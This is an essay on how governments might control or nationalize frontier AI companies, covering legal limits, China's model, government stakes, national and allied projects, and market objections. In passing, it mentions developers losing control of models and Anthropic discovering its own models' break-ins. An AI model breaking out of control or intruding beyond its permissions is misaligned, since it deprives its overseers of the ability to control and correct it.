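In April 1952, hours before a steelworkers' strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them supplying the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress, which had considered and rejected such a power for labor disputes in 1947. At the time, the Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers thought the procedure was too slow, and Congress let that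 part of the act lapse in 1953. A president who seized OpenAI without authority from Congress would therefore probably lose in court. Congress could authorize a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation.

Trade secrets can also be property. The chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its pesticide research so it could sell the pesticides, and it sued when Congress let the agency publish safety data and use it to judge competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency disclosed data it had received under a legal promise of secrecy between 1972 and 1978. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the terms, because it then knew what it would have to give up to sell a pesticide.

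By the same reasoning, Congress could make public disclosure a condition of selling future AI models. The government might have to compensate companies if it published test results they had already given to CAISI under a promise of secrecy. A model that never leaves the company is a harder case, because the developer would get no permission to sell in return for its secrets. Requiring confidential reports to officials is less of a problem, since competitors would not see them.

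A government inspector normally needs a warrant to enter a private business without its consent. The Supreme Court settled this in 1978, after the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned away a federal workplace inspector. The warrant is fairly easy to get, because the agency can rely on a neutral inspection plan instead of evidence that the company broke a rule. The court has exempted only a few industries with a long history of close regulation. In 2015 it counted four, none of which covers AI companies: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep resident inspectors at reactors because the owners accept inspection as a condition of their license. Congress could put evaluators inside AI companies in the same way if it first created a license.

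The First Amendment limits both what the government can stop a company from publishing and what it can make a company say. The encryption cases left open how far officials can license the publication of code, and courts have yet to settle whether model weights count as speech. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 compel companies to speak, which courts usually accept when the law requires plain facts about a product. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably gone too far in making social media companies explain to the state how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could argue that its estimate of catastrophic risk is also a contested opinion, though it would have a weaker argument against reporting how many times it lost control of a model.

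People who work with state secrets have much less protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

Congress could overcome most of these limits by writing license conditions in advance or paying compensation, so the limits mainly prevent officials from improvising. They also let the developer challenge the government in public. Anthropic's lawsuit forced the Pentagon to defend its four-page memorandum before a judge, whereas a federal laboratory could hardly have sued the department that owned it.

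### How China steers its companies

Chinese officials face fewer legal obstacles but have still left the leading AI developers in private hands. Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Officials can also steer companies through Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power, according to The Cairo Review. Companies have no independent court that could overturn official guidance.

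The same article explains why officials might not want to own the companies. A nationalized developer could lose its best engineers or slow down as it began to answer to bureaucrats instead of customers. The Chinese state has instead supported private companies. State-owned enterprises are expanding their computing capacity, and the current five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services and the evaluation of models. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, while Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. This comparison calls for caution because Chinese military contracts are harder for outsiders to trace.

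In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would also exempt technology that Chinese companies have already made public. The American order on Fable 5, by contrast, cut off foreign users' online access. Until the Chinese government adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

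The United States may be moving toward a version of this system, which some analysts call soft nationalization. Under soft nationalization, state control grows while companies remain privately owned. The Cairo Review expects Washington to begin with reports and tests, then approve sensitive uses, and eventually run classified work with priority access to chips and electricity. Formal nationalization would be a last resort after a crisis. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI that surpasses people.

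The argument for this forecast is mostly practical. A government that wants secure weights, early access and a veto over certain customers can get each through a separate rule or contract. A takeover would be slow and expensive, and it would remove the competition that put American companies ahead. Google's AI laboratory would also be hard to separate from the rest of Google. Officials would therefore try security clearances, permits for large training runs or seats on company boards before trying to buy anything.

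The record of 2026 fits this forecast well. But calling inspections and reporting rules "soft nationalization" can mislead, because they are ordinary regulation, like the government's certification of airlines' planes. The term better fits the secret whitelists and unexplained requests, through which officials gain control over a company's decisions without the published rules that bind an ordinary regulator.

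### The government as shareholder

Senator Bernie Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* presents public ownership as a question of who will control the technology and benefit from it. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares to a public fund, according to Fortune (2026).

President Trump has also shown interest in stakes. He had already made deals for partial government ownership of U.S. Steel, Intel, Westinghouse and about 15 companies in rare-earth mining or quantum computing (Meyerson, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, told other technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized," according to Fortune. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the Sanders bill and warned against federal stakes in AI companies (Ma, 2026).

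A government with a large stake in an AI company would lose money if it delayed a profitable model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it promoted the reactors it was supposed to regulate. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that companies might accept public ownership because they expect favorable policies in return. It recommends taxing AI's energy use and building publicly run AI as an alternative to the companies' products.

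A golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits, would avoid much of this conflict. The US government obtained one in 2025 when it approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, and it can now block the company from, for example, moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh. In China, a state-backed fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and gained the right to name a director. The OpenAI Foundation has similar powers over OpenAI, but it also owns a large stake in the company, which gives it a financial reason not to use them.

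A golden share in an AI company would be useful only if its veto covered the right decisions. Control over the company's headquarters, for example, would give the government no control over a training run. Officials would also need staff who understood the models. Without rules on when to use the veto, the president could use it to reward friends and punish critics.

### Laboratories that companies run for the state

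Public ownership went further in the weapons program, where the government owned the sites and hired companies or universities to run them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a more modest arrangement of this kind, in which an outside organization would run a federally funded research center for the Commerce Department. The center could recruit from the same people as industry, which an ordinary government office struggles to do, and would not depend on commercial sales. It would give the department expertise but would not put frontier models under public ownership.

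The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suggest a larger step in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). If investors gave up on the two companies, the government could turn them into national laboratories. This would be cheaper than buying them at their present value, and their owners would have less reason to resist. But a company close to bankruptcy might already be losing its best researchers, and Google and the Chinese developers would keep developing frontier AI.

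Los Alamos and Hanford showed that contractors can do difficult work quickly for the government. Rocky Flats showed that the arrangement can blur responsibility, since prosecutors charged the contractor but not the department that owned the plant. A government-owned AI laboratory run by a contractor would therefore need an independent inspector from the start, which the weapons plants did not have.

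### Aschenbrenner's Project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a widely discussed case for a single national effort. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build AI much smarter than people.

He thought cloud providers, AI companies and the government might form a joint venture, and he did not expect the military to hire every researcher. The Defense Department would treat the venture much as it treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would merge their work more or less voluntarily. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could later sell civilian uses of the technology, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build passenger jets.

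Security is central to his argument. He thinks no private company can keep its model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service, because protecting them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that only a state can provide. He also argues that a chief executive should not command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and military traditions have restrained governments for centuries, he says, while the AI companies' own special structures failed the first time they were tested. He adds that a single project could use some of its lead to work on safety, while a company that delays a training run may lose to a competitor.

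The security argument is the best supported. RAND's highest security levels do seem to require government help, and the known intrusions at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not require the skills of an elite spy agency. But Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite army guards and wartime controls. A government would also inherit the companies' equipment. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) agrees that security at the leading developers is far too weak, but warns that a national project built from today's components could end up with Chinese sabotage inside its data centers. Replacing those supply chains would take years.

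Aschenbrenner is right that OpenAI's board could not enforce its decision in 2023, while presidents have kept control of nuclear weapons since 1945. He recommends that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because almost nobody in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Senate confirmation would help only a little. The Senate confirmed the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, and a congressional committee had a legal right to full information about their work, yet the Green Run stayed secret for decades. An AI project would need a way to get bad news to people outside its chain of command.

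His hope that one project would move more carefully also depends on what its leaders fear. The Manhattan Project had no domestic competitor, yet it skipped pilot plants and stacked plutonium by hand. He expects his project to face a Chinese rival, so its directors could feel the same pressure to hurry as company executives do.

The merger might not be very voluntary either. A national project would probably have to absorb friendly developers and block others, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the government could do this without buying any company, by taking control of most of the necessary computing power so that nobody else could train a frontier model. By December 2026 officials were examining unreleased models and telling companies which research to pause, much as Aschenbrenner's forecast of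 growing state involvement had implied. But the companies remained separate, and Congress had not approved anything like the money he described.

### Sharing the work with allies

Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, modeled on the F-35 fighter, which the American government developed with Lockheed Martin and several allied countries. Each partner received technology and a place in the queue according to how much money it contributed. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

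Belfield compares private, national and allied projects and ranks the allied one best on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The national project ranks first for security and the private one for feasibility. Belfield offers these rankings as judgments to start a discussion. The reasoning for the allied project is plausible, because several governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse the model, and a rival country might feel less threatened by a group than by one state. Allies would also have bargaining power, since the Netherlands supplies the machines that make advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips.

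In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle-sized countries develop advanced AI together, without the United States or China. These countries would pool money, chips, data and researchers, much as European countries did to build particle accelerators at CERN and airliners at Airbus. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Middle-sized countries must therefore either depend on foreign models, which the owners can withdraw, or do without them and fall behind.

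The case for pooling starts from the fact that training a model costs the same for one country as for twenty. The cost of running it grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. The memo projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the chip cluster it needs from $3 billion to nearly $21 billion. A group of governments could manage these sums, which are large for one.

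Its figures on talent are less persuasive. The group counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who were born elsewhere, now work for American companies and might not move back. The partners would still need chips that American companies sell, as the memo acknowledges, so Washington could slow the project by blocking their export.

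*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a strategic asset that the developers' home governments control and other countries depend on. The export order on Fable 5 and the White House's request to hold models back from British testers have since strengthened this argument. The public genome project, in which laboratories in several countries kept pace with Celera, offers only limited encouragement to countries that want to reduce this dependence, because the genome, unlike frontier AI, was a fixed target.

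Sharing secrets among allies has gone badly before. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with a group of scientists vetted by Britain, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. One of Aschenbrenner's models for an alliance is the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised to cooperate on the bomb. Few members of Congress knew about the agreement when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most of the cooperation. An AI partnership would be safer from such a reversal if legislatures approved it openly at the start.

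### Taking over the companies

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman rejects shares and partnerships. He argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men, and that the public should seize the companies without paying for them. He treats this as a question of sovereignty, and points to the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which he thinks regulators could not act until a model threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

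Ackerman names the Defense Production Act as the legal tool for nationalization, but the Act no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution requires compensation even when Congress approves a seizure. Ackerman notes that readers thought of France, which paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. If the government had to pay $1 trillion for OpenAI, the highest valuation analysts expected in a public share sale, the price would be about 49 times what federal agencies put into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

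A government that took over an AI laboratory might also get less than it expected, because the staff could leave. A former engineer at a frontier AI company, writing as jhallard (2026), considers this problem in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, assuming that officials could change the law in an emergency. The Defense Production Act dates from an era of steel and heavy industry, and an AI laboratory depends much more on its staff than those industries do. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. Departures may matter less as AI does more of the research.

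The socialist magazine Jacobin also doubts that a change of owner would be enough. Its article *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that elites could keep control of a publicly owned company, and that workers whose jobs AI threatens have a stake in its future. The weapons program supports this view, since the public owned Hanford but the people living downwind had no say in what it released.

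### Markets and the danger of a single project

Adam Thierer opposes every form of government ownership. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) sets out his view that markets are a process of discovery in which many firms try different ideas and customers choose among them. He argues that government shareholders would have to decide which firms deserved support and which uses mattered, so political connections could count for more than good products. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) rejects public ownership on similar free-market grounds.

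The history partly supports Thierer, since small outside firms made the most use of AT&T's patents after the government opened them. But state programs have done well when they had a clear target, such as building a bomb or sequencing the human genome. Much of the early research behind AI also depended on public grants. Competition is probably most valuable for finding uses of AI that nobody has planned.

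His warning about favoritism is stronger, though favoritism does not depend on government ownership. In 2026 officials influenced which customers received powerful models without owning a share in the companies that made them. Published rules and appeals would address that problem with or without government ownership.

A single national project could also give whoever controlled it too much power. Belfield worries that a government could use it to undermine democracy. Aschenbrenner argues that a company whose chief executive could overpower the state is the greater danger, and that Americans don't rely on private ownership of nuclear weapons to restrain their armed forces. But AI is much more useful than nuclear weapons for watching a population. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, although the department could turn to other suppliers.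 An official who refused in a government-directed project could lose their job.

A single project would also remove useful comparisons between developers. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's accident prompted it to look. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because critics thought Los Alamos needed competition, and the two have since checked each other's designs. A government could likewise set up two competing AI laboratories. But because both weapons laboratories answered to the same agency, the arrangement was better at catching technical mistakes than at preventing officials from misusing the weapons.
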